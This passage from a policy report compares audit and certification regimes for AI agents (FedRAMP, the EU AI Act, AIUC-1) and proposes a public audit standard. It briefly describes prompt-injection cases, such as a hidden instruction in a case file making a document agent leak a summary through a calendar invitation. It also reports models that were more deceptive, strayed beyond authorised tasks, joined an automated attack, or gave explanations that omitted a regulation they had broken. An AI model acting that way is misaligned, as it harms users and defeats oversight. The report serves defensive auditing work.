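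OpenAI adds features to its edition through FedRAMP's process for reporting significant changes. A "transformative" change requires 30 business days' notice, which would rule out a next-day release unless the vendor gave notice before the public launch or put the change in a less serious category. Fast releases help agencies that want better models but leave them little time to run their own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models agencies received, took part in that summer's automated attack on Hugging Face.

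People's time is likely to be the main expense when the start-up changes the hiring agent's model. Suppose the start-up tests each model on 2,000 applications, five times each, at 5 cents a run. The 10,000 runs cost $500. If recruiters need three minutes to judge each application, producing the reference answers takes 100 hours. The start-up can reuse those answers for the next model. If that model's answers differ from them in 10% of cases, recruiters need another ten hours to read those 200 applications.

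The cost grows if the three customers use different models. Suppose the US company moves to a new model in July, the agency gets it in October, and the EU employer waits for the start-up to complete its documents. The start-up then has to maintain and test two models at once, and explain why the same candidate ranks fourth in one edition and ninth in another.

### The dispute over Siri AI in Europe

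Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, can take actions across a user's applications. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple announced in June that users in the EU would not get it at launch on iPhones, iPads or the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone. They could still use it on Macs and the Vision headset.

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access on equal terms. Apple said the regulators' interpretation would require it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other applications without essential protections. It had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which competing assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to introduce this over 18 months, while Siri AI was already on sale. Apple says the European Commission rejected this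 and every other proposal.

The Commission disputed that account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, and that no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time.

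The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The DMA lets Apple launch Siri AI, but only on a condition that Apple says it can't yet meet safely. The security concern is real, because an assistant with access to messages and payments is an attractive target for prompt injection. But the concern applies to Siri AI as well as its competitors, so it is a better argument for strict safeguards on every assistant than for giving Apple's a head start.

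Apple may have had other motives too, though these reports don't prove what it intended. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission, and that in October he expected it to last at least another five months. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) says the software probably wasn't ready, since the test version still lacked many languages. It reported in November that Apple now described the talks as constructive, and guessed that Siri AI would arrive in spring 2027.

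Neither side describes the AI Act as the obstacle. The Act doesn't distinguish between phones and laptops, so a problem under it would probably have kept Siri AI off European Macs as well. The DMA applies to the largest platforms, so the hiring start-up has little to fear from the DMA itself. The start-up could even benefit if Apple had to give outside agents the same access to an iPhone that Siri AI has.

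### Cost, time and small vendors

In August 2025, GSA said the FedRAMP 20x pilot had cut the authorisation process from months to a few weeks, and that FedRAMP had authorised 124 new cloud services so far that fiscal year. GSA was promoting its own programme, but it also acknowledged that the focus on quick authorisations would affect FedRAMP's other projects.

A vendor can spend many months preparing for a review that takes a few weeks. OpenAI announced its Moderate authorisation in April 2026, eight months after FedRAMP opened its fast track for AI services. It had to put security measures in place, collect evidence and go through several rounds of review. OpenAI has a large security team and had help from FedRAMP, so a start-up may not be able to do the same work faster.

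OpenAI doesn't say what that work costs, but much of the cost would be fixed, which favours vendors with many customers. If a separate government edition cost $600,000 a year to run, a start-up with three agency customers would have to recover $200,000 from each, while a large vendor with 300 would need $2,000 from each. The EU sale involves no fee for an outside assessor, because the start-up assesses its own hiring agent, but a ten-person company would use a tenth of its staff if one employee worked full time on the technical file.

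Small vendors have some options. They can enter FedRAMP at Class A with an existing SOC 2 report, although an agency may want a higher class for applications that hold a lot of personal data. They can also use an intermediary. Sierra's *Certification Equips U.S. Government Agencies to Transform Customer Experience* describes how its customer service agent reached agencies with the support of Knox Systems, which helps software companies obtain FedRAMP certification. Sierra already serves some of the world's largest businesses, so its success is weak evidence that a company with ten employees could do the same. Distributors such as Carahsoft, which Edwards says sells Vanta's product to agencies, help with purchasing but don't remove the need for certification.

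Even a certified start-up may lose on price. Under the government purchasing programme OneGov, Microsoft (2025) offered some agencies Copilot at no additional cost for up to 12 months. Vendors need FedRAMP certification to take part in OneGov, but certification doesn't help a small vendor afford a year without revenue. The rules don't exclude small vendors outright, and the totals for certified products don't show how many vendors the cost has put off.

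### Barriers that certification does not remove

The Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk arose from a dispute over how the government could use the company's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

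The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

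A supplier's power to change a model after delivery is a legitimate security concern, but most companies that host models have the same power. Anthropic stood apart because of a disagreement about permitted uses, which FedRAMP doesn't assess. Certification could remove the reason Microsoft gave for leaving Anthropic's models out of its government clouds, but the Pentagon's designation would remain. If the hiring start-up had built its agent on Claude, it could lose a defence customer even if its own product had no faults.

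OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), shortly before the planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

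Those faults would matter greatly in an agent with access to an employer's mailbox, but FedRAMP's security indicators would not have kept the model out of a certified service. The start-up would have had to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra in November because of a standard that OpenAI wrote for itself and can change without asking its customers.

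## What a public audit standard would need to cover

A company choosing an agent today has to combine several kinds of assurance. One document may describe how the vendor manages its AI, and another how it secures its servers. A private certificate may show that the agent passed tests but omit the results. The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | Subject | Examiner | Evidence | Renewal | What the public sees | Consequence of failure |
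|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent product, within the vendor's chosen scope | An auditor the vendor picks, and AIUC | Policies, settings, records and tests | Yearly audit; quarterly tests | The requirements, and whatever the vendor announces | No certificate |
| Singapore's framework | A company's use of agents | The company itself | The company's choice | None set | Nothing required | None, though other laws apply |
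| NIST's AI RMF | An organisation's handling of AI risk | The organisation itself | The organisation's choice | None set | Nothing required | None, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| FedRAMP 20x, Class C | The security of a cloud service | An assessor the vendor picks, then FedRAMP | Automated checks, daily figures and code | Continuing checks; every indicator at least yearly | A Marketplace entry; agencies see more | Refusal or loss of certification |
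| EU AI Act, for a recruitment agent from December 2027 | A high-risk system | The vendor; regulators can check later | Technical file, tests and logs | After a substantial modification | An entry in an EU database | For most breaches, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certifier the vendor picks | Documents, interviews and samples | Three years, with yearly visits | Usually a scope statement | Refusal or loss of the certificate |

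None of these regimes requires an outside tester to measure how an agent behaves and publish the result. AIUC-1 comes closest, but its test results stay private and several of its most useful controls are optional. FedRAMP collects the best continuing evidence, but that evidence covers security, not behaviour. The AI Act carries the heaviest penalties, but the vendor of a recruitment agent assesses its own product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides little evidence about any one agent. UL Solutions, a certifier, states in its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) that certification does not guarantee the safety, legality or performance of a specific AI system.

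A public standard would have to certify a particular agent in a particular configuration. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC uses the term "operating envelope" for the tasks, users, data, tools, transaction limits and approval rules within which an organisation has approved an agent to work. A vendor could get a certificate for the envelope it tested. A bank that connected the agent to its own payment system would be outside that envelope and would need a supplementary audit of the connection.

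### Ten testable requirements

The requirements proposed below combine the strongest parts of the existing regimes and fill some of the gaps between them. No standards body has adopted this proposal, and its figures are illustrative.

| Area | Requirement | Evidence | Failing example | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | The certificate lists every model, instruction version, tool, credential, data source and memory store, and the list matches the running agent | The list, compared with the running configuration and the identity server | The document agent has a calendar tool that is not on the list | FedRAMP, for the boundary of a cloud service |
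| Identity and delegation | Every action traces to one agent, one person and one valid grant; a cancelled grant stops working within a minute | Token and service logs; a cancellation test | Agent B can still pay three minutes after Alvarez cancels the trip | FedRAMP's access indicator, in part; agent identity is optional in AIUC-1 |
| Permitted actions and approvals | Software outside the model blocks unlisted actions, and holds high-risk ones until a named person approves the exact action | Attempts at forbidden actions; approval records; planted bad requests | A click in the chat window lets the agent email a press address | AIUC-1 for tool limits; approval is optional |
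| Data handling | The agent gives nobody information that person may not see | Tests from accounts with different access rights | A property analyst obtains a hotel's revenue through a series of questions | AIUC-1, for limits on data access |
| Security and reliability tests | On tasks sampled from real work, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below a limit published beforehand; outside testers also attack this agent specifically | Sampled tasks, repeated runs and attack records | The vendor makes 2,000 test cases by rewording 40 scenarios | AIUC-1's quarterly tests, which have no common pass mark |
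| Logs | An auditor can reconstruct any sampled action from complete records that nobody can alter unnoticed | Fifty reconstructed actions; a deliberate alteration that triggers an alert | The mail gateway shows an email that is missing from the agent's log | The AI Act for high-risk systems, without protection against tampering |
| Outside components | The vendor names each supplier, and detects a change in a supplier's model within a day | Supplier contracts; results of a fixed daily test | The vendor learns of a new model version from a customer's complaint | AIUC-1 for checks on suppliers |
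| Change control | No listed change reaches customers before the agent passes the matching retest | Change log, running configuration and dated test reports | A new model goes live on Monday and the tests run on Friday | FedRAMP for notices; the AI Act for substantial modifications |
| Incidents and shutdown | Staff can stop the agent and cancel all its credentials within five minutes, without losing records | An unannounced drill | The agent stops, but a second agent finishes the job it passed on | The AI Act for high-risk systems; voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA |
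| Disclosure | A public register gives the scope, versions, dates, limits, failure rates and unrepaired faults | The register entry, compared with the full report | The vendor announces 2,000 scenarios but not how many the agent failed | FedRAMP's Marketplace, for certification status only |

The standard could specify how to measure failures, require each vendor to publish its failure limit before testing starts, and set maximum rates only for a few kinds of harm, such as payments to people under sanctions. A single limit for all agents would make little sense, because a failure rate of 0.5% might be acceptable for an agent that sorts public comments and disastrous for one that pays benefits. Vendors could still choose lenient limits, but their customers would be able to see them.

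The logs should record actions rather than the model's stated reasoning. AIUC argues that a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it used, and recommends logging inputs, retrieved material, tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences. The procurement experiment supports this, because some models' explanations for choosing an uncertified supplier omitted the regulation they had broken.

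A record can also be authentic and still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring system that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital signature on such a record would prove that nobody had altered it, but not that it covered the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. For the document agent, a log of March emails would have to disclose the hour lost in the storage migration.

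### Which changes should trigger a retest

FedRAMP has the most detailed rules on changes, and its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives examples for AI. Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services is an "adaptive" change, which the vendor can report afterwards. A new AI capability that affects federal data differently is "transformative", so the vendor must announce its initial plans and then its final plans before starting.

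This division is reasonable for data security, since a new model on the same servers may not create any new way for data to leave. But it works badly for behaviour, because a new model can change almost everything an agent does.

AIUC-1 suggests formal approval for changes that move evaluation results by 10%, but a vendor can find out whether a change does that only by running the evaluations. The trigger for a retest therefore has to be the kind of change being made, which the vendor knows beforehand. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a much fuller list of such changes, including new memory, new data sources, wider transaction authority and a different customer population. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one, provided the organisation can show which parts of the system the change leaves alone. Showing this is feasible for a higher spending limit but close to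 impossible for a new model.

The table turns this into a proposed schedule.

| Component | Change | Retest before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New version, supplier, fine-tuning or safety settings | Full retest: 2,000 sampled tasks, newly designed attacks, and checks of approvals, logs and shutdown |
| Model | Unannounced change, found by the daily test | Return to a fixed version; if there is none, suspend high-risk actions until the agent passes a full retest |
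| Prompt | Spelling or layout | 200 sampled tasks |
| Prompt | A goal, rule or limit | 600 tasks involving the new text, 200 others, and attempts to make the agent ignore it |
| Tool | Repair that leaves the tool's powers unchanged | 200 tasks that use the tool |
| Tool | New tool, or new power to send, pay, delete or run code | 600 tasks that use it, and attacks combining it with each data source the agent can read |
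| Permission | Narrower access or a lower limit | 200 tasks, with a search for attempts to get around the restriction |
| Permission | Wider access or a higher limit | 600 tasks, attempts just beyond the new limit, and attacks aimed at the new data or powers |
| Memory or data | New source that outsiders can write to | 200 tasks, and attacks planted in that source |

By the rule of three, 600 tasks without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. A fault that affects 2% of tasks has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in a retest of 200 tasks, but one that affects 0.1% has only an 18% chance. A retest of that size therefore suits only changes that are unlikely to introduce rare faults.

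Detecting a decline takes more tests than detecting a serious fault. Suppose the old model failed 1% of tasks and the new one fails 2%. If the vendor ran 200 tasks on each, it would expect two failures from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the vendor would need to run about 1,800 tasks on each model. This is the main reason to require 2,000 tasks when the model changes.

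The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of tasks. Suppose the law firm gives its document agent a calendar tool. The firm has already restricted the email tool to one outside lawyer, so an instruction hidden in a case file cannot make the agent email the file to a stranger. But such an instruction could now make the agent put a summary of the case in a calendar invitation and send it to anyone, and a test of the calendar tool alone would not reveal this.

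Small changes also add up. If ten edits each lower an agent's success rate by one percentage point, the rate falls from 95% to 85% without any single edit looking serious. Each retest should therefore compare the agent with the certified version, not the previous one. The agent should have a full retest after ten small changes or three months, whichever comes first. Because vendors would classify their own changes, the auditor should also check a sample of the change log for changes whose severity the vendor understated.

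Some changes start outside the vendor's control. These include routine model updates, a risk described in Oxford Law Blogs (2026), and newly discovered attacks, which can make an unchanged agent unsafe. The body running the standard should therefore be able to order a test of every certified agent built on the affected model.

An urgent security repair shouldn't have to wait for a 2,000-task retest. FedRAMP lets vendors make emergency changes first and complete the notices and assessment afterwards. A public standard could do the same, with the register showing "retest pending" until the retest is done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that findings from audits of leading AI developers should state the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

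### What would make the standard public

AIUC-1 is free to read, but one company decides what it requires. Free access is only part of what "public" should mean, and many standards lack even that. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. A certification firm can easily afford that, but a rejected job applicant who wants to check whether the certifier followed the rules may not think it worth the money.

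The drafting should be open too. FedRAMP released *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, its draft advice on classifying changes, for public comment. The editors of an agent standard could go further by publishing every comment, the commenter's employer, and why they accepted or rejected the comment. Outsiders could then see which companies had asked for a weaker requirement, which they cannot do with the European AI standards.

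Published results need enough detail for buyers to compare agents, but not enough to help someone attack them. An entry might show that testers examined version 4.2 of the document agent in November, that it failed 3 of 2,000 sampled tasks against a limit of 0.5%, and that 4 of 60 attacks designed for it succeeded. Three failures give an upper bound of about 0.39% on the failure rate, so the agent passes on reliability, but a buyer would also see that it remains vulnerable to attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted reports while boards, executives and some regulators receive the full text. The same arrangement could keep the wording of the four successful attacks confidential until the vendor fixes the weakness.

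People outside the contract also need a way to contest a certificate. A customer, researcher or rejected applicant could submit specific evidence that an agent does not meet a requirement. The certifier would have 30 days to answer, and the complainant could then appeal to a panel that neither the vendor nor the certifier pays. The panel would need the power to demand logs, because an applicant may have only a rejection email. Vendors should be able to correct factual errors before the panel rules. The panel should also dismiss complaints that include no evidence, since competitors would have a motive to file them.

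### Auditors who can find what the vendor missed

Accreditation is the usual way to check that auditors are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 covers conflicts of interest, technical competence and the use of outside experts, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Some firms could adapt quickly, such as BSI, which already audits operational controls for AIUC-1 and which three national bodies have accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. But an auditor who can assess a management system may not be able to attack an agent, so accreditation should include a practical test in which auditors examine agents with planted faults.

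The firm that helps a vendor prepare for an audit should not also test the vendor's agent. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC identifies gaps, works with the vendor to close them, and then runs the technical tests before the audit. This adds to AIUC's existing conflict of interest. Schellman, the auditor, says it acts only as an assessor, which is the right arrangement, but AIUC still tests the agent.

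Financial independence may still leave an auditor with the same blind spots as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that audit teams increasingly use AI agents of their own. If the auditor's agent and the vendor's agent run on the same model, a hidden instruction that deceives one may well deceive the other. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to:

**effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

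Here *n* is the number of reviewers and ρ measures how strongly their mistakes coincide, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The paper cites an earlier study which found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent opinions, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.44. Those judges were grading text rather than auditing agents, so the figure for audits could differ.

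Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade audits on two things besides financial independence: how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and how hard it would be for the vendor to falsify the evidence. In their model, an outside firm that uses the vendor's model family finds and reports only 8.9% of the missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records finds and reports 51.6%. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, and the researchers warn that the magnitudes depend on what they assumed. The result is still a good reason not to assume that an external auditor is independent.

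Summarising each audit by its lowest grade prevents an auditor's prestige from offsetting logs that the vendor could have rewritten, but it hides large differences, so the register should show all three grades. The standard should also require auditors to check exact rules, such as transaction limits, with ordinary code, and to disclose any model they share with the vendor. A named person should sign the verdict.

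There may be too few qualified auditors at first. Gaia-X, a European initiative that labels trustworthy cloud services, suspended a requirement to use an accredited notary for its higher labels until at least three independent notaries were available (Gaia-X, *Changelog*, 2026). An agent standard could likewise remain optional until buyers had a real choice of auditors. Making it compulsory sooner would pressure the accreditation body to approve weak firms.

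### Who should run it and who should pay

| Possible owner | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can publish the text free, keep a register and use the standard in its own purchasing | Budgets and politics can delay it, and the government is also a customer |
| Formal standards body | Has established procedures for comments and votes | Works slowly, often sells the text, and gives well-funded companies more influence |
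| Industry consortium | Has technical knowledge and can move fast | Its members write tests that their own products must pass |
| Insurer | Loses money on some failures and collects data on claims | Has little reason to prevent harm it does not insure |

No single owner is satisfactory, but the work can be divided. A public agency could own the text and the register, existing accreditation bodies could supervise competing auditors, and insurers could contribute claims data without deciding who passes. NIST is the most plausible American candidate. Its agent initiative creates no binding rules, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence purchasing and supervision. The delays to its security overlays show that it would need more money and staff. Foreign buyers might distrust a standard that one government controls, which is a reason for an international body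 to adopt the text once it is stable.

Auditors also need supervision. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe waiting periods when moving between audit firms and AI companies. The paper's many authors include two AIUC employees and one from UL Solutions. Both companies could benefit from more auditing, though several of these recommendations would also constrain companies like them.

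Vendors should pay for audits, because they profit from the agents and can spread the cost across customers. But they shouldn't choose the auditor. Vendors could pay into a common fund that assigns each of them an accredited auditor with the relevant skills and no recent ties to that vendor. If the fund covered 200 audits a year at an average of $60,000 each, it would need $12 million annually. A flat fee would charge a ten-person start-up as much as Microsoft, so the fee could depend partly on revenue from the certified agent.

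An assigned auditor gains nothing by being lenient, but it also has less reason to work quickly or well. The fund could address this by occasionally including an agent with known faults among an auditor's assignments and sending less work to auditors that miss the faults. It should also count false alarms, since an auditor could otherwise get a perfect score by reporting everything as a fault.

### Reusing evidence for FedRAMP and the AI Act

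A vendor shouldn't have to repeat a test for each regime if the scope, version and date match. FedRAMP already accepts a recent SOC 2 report from applicants for its entry level. Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) lists building on commercial security frameworks as one of the programme's goals. The table shows where evidence from an agent audit could help.

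| Evidence | Use for FedRAMP | Use under the AI Act, for a high-risk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and change log | Indicator on logging changes | Technical file; deciding whether a modification is substantial |
| Permission and cancellation tests | Indicator on access | Security against misuse |
| Logs of actions and approvals | Monitoring and investigation of incidents | Automatic logging and human oversight |
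| Attack tests | Detection of vulnerabilities | Risk management and security |
| Reliability tests | Little direct use | Accuracy and risk management |
| Shutdown drill | Incident response | Ability to stop the system |

Software can do some of the sorting. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's tool, which records what an agent does and packages the records as evidence for five provisions of the AI Act, including those on logging and human oversight. It adds a cryptographic fingerprint to each package so that later changes can be detected. This could save much clerical work, but a log filed under the article on human oversight doesn't prove that the reviewer read anything before clicking "approve".

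An agent audit certificate could not replace FedRAMP certification, because the audit would not cover the vendor's whole cloud service or its deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities. A reliable agent may run on a badly patched server. An agency also could not simply require the new certificate when buying an agent, because FedRAMP restricts the security requirements agencies can add.

Meeting a public audit standard would not replace complying with the AI Act either. The vendor of the hiring agent would still have to examine its data for bias, prepare the documents the Act requires, register the system and report serious incidents. Only a European standard cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity, so a regulator could accept a certificate under any other standard as evidence and still find a breach.

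### Whether a standard now would be premature

Opponents can point to how fast the subject is changing. Singapore revised its framework within four months. AIUC-1 did not add requirements on generated code and leaked passwords until July 2026, so a standard fixed a year earlier might have omitted both. Tests also become outdated quickly. In the government experiment on hijacking, newly designed attacks were far more effective than the older ones. An agent trained to resist the attacks in an official test could have passed while remaining easy to hijack.

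A standard could also reward paperwork. Checking that a vendor has a policy on human approval costs less than finding out whether its approvers notice bad requests, so auditors competing on price will prefer to check the policy. Large vendors can hire people to write policies, so the standard might keep small competitors out without making any agent safer. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour auditing, warn that it could become a "checkbox exercise". Ghanem and Al-Bander say that even the minimum grades they suggest for high-risk systems are placeholders.

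Buyers aren't waiting for a public standard. UiPath, Lovable and BlackLine already advertise AIUC-1 certificates, and the American accountants' institute has joined AIUC in offering certification. Schellman, which sells audits that cover AI governance, reports that corporate buyers increasingly ask about the subject when they evaluate vendors. If public bodies delay, private schemes will set the expectations, and buyers will know less about how certification decisions are made than they would under a public standard.

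This reply rebuts the argument for doing nothing, but some requirements are much closer to ready than others. Engineers already know how to give an agent its own identity, cancel a token, preserve a log and stop a program. A standard could set pass marks for these now, and those pass marks would remain useful even if the underlying models changed completely.

Tests of behaviour and resistance to attack need a more cautious start. For the first two years, the standard could require vendors to publish results from a common method without setting a pass mark. The body running the standard would update the attacks every quarter and keep some of them secret, so that vendors could not prepare for the exact test. After two years, that body could use the results from many agents to set pass marks.

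Each requirement should also expire after two years unless the evidence justifies renewing it. The body could compare incidents per million actions for certified and uncertified agents doing similar work, and check how many planted faults each requirement helped auditors find. A requirement that produced many policy documents but helped auditors find no faults would lapse unless someone showed another benefit.
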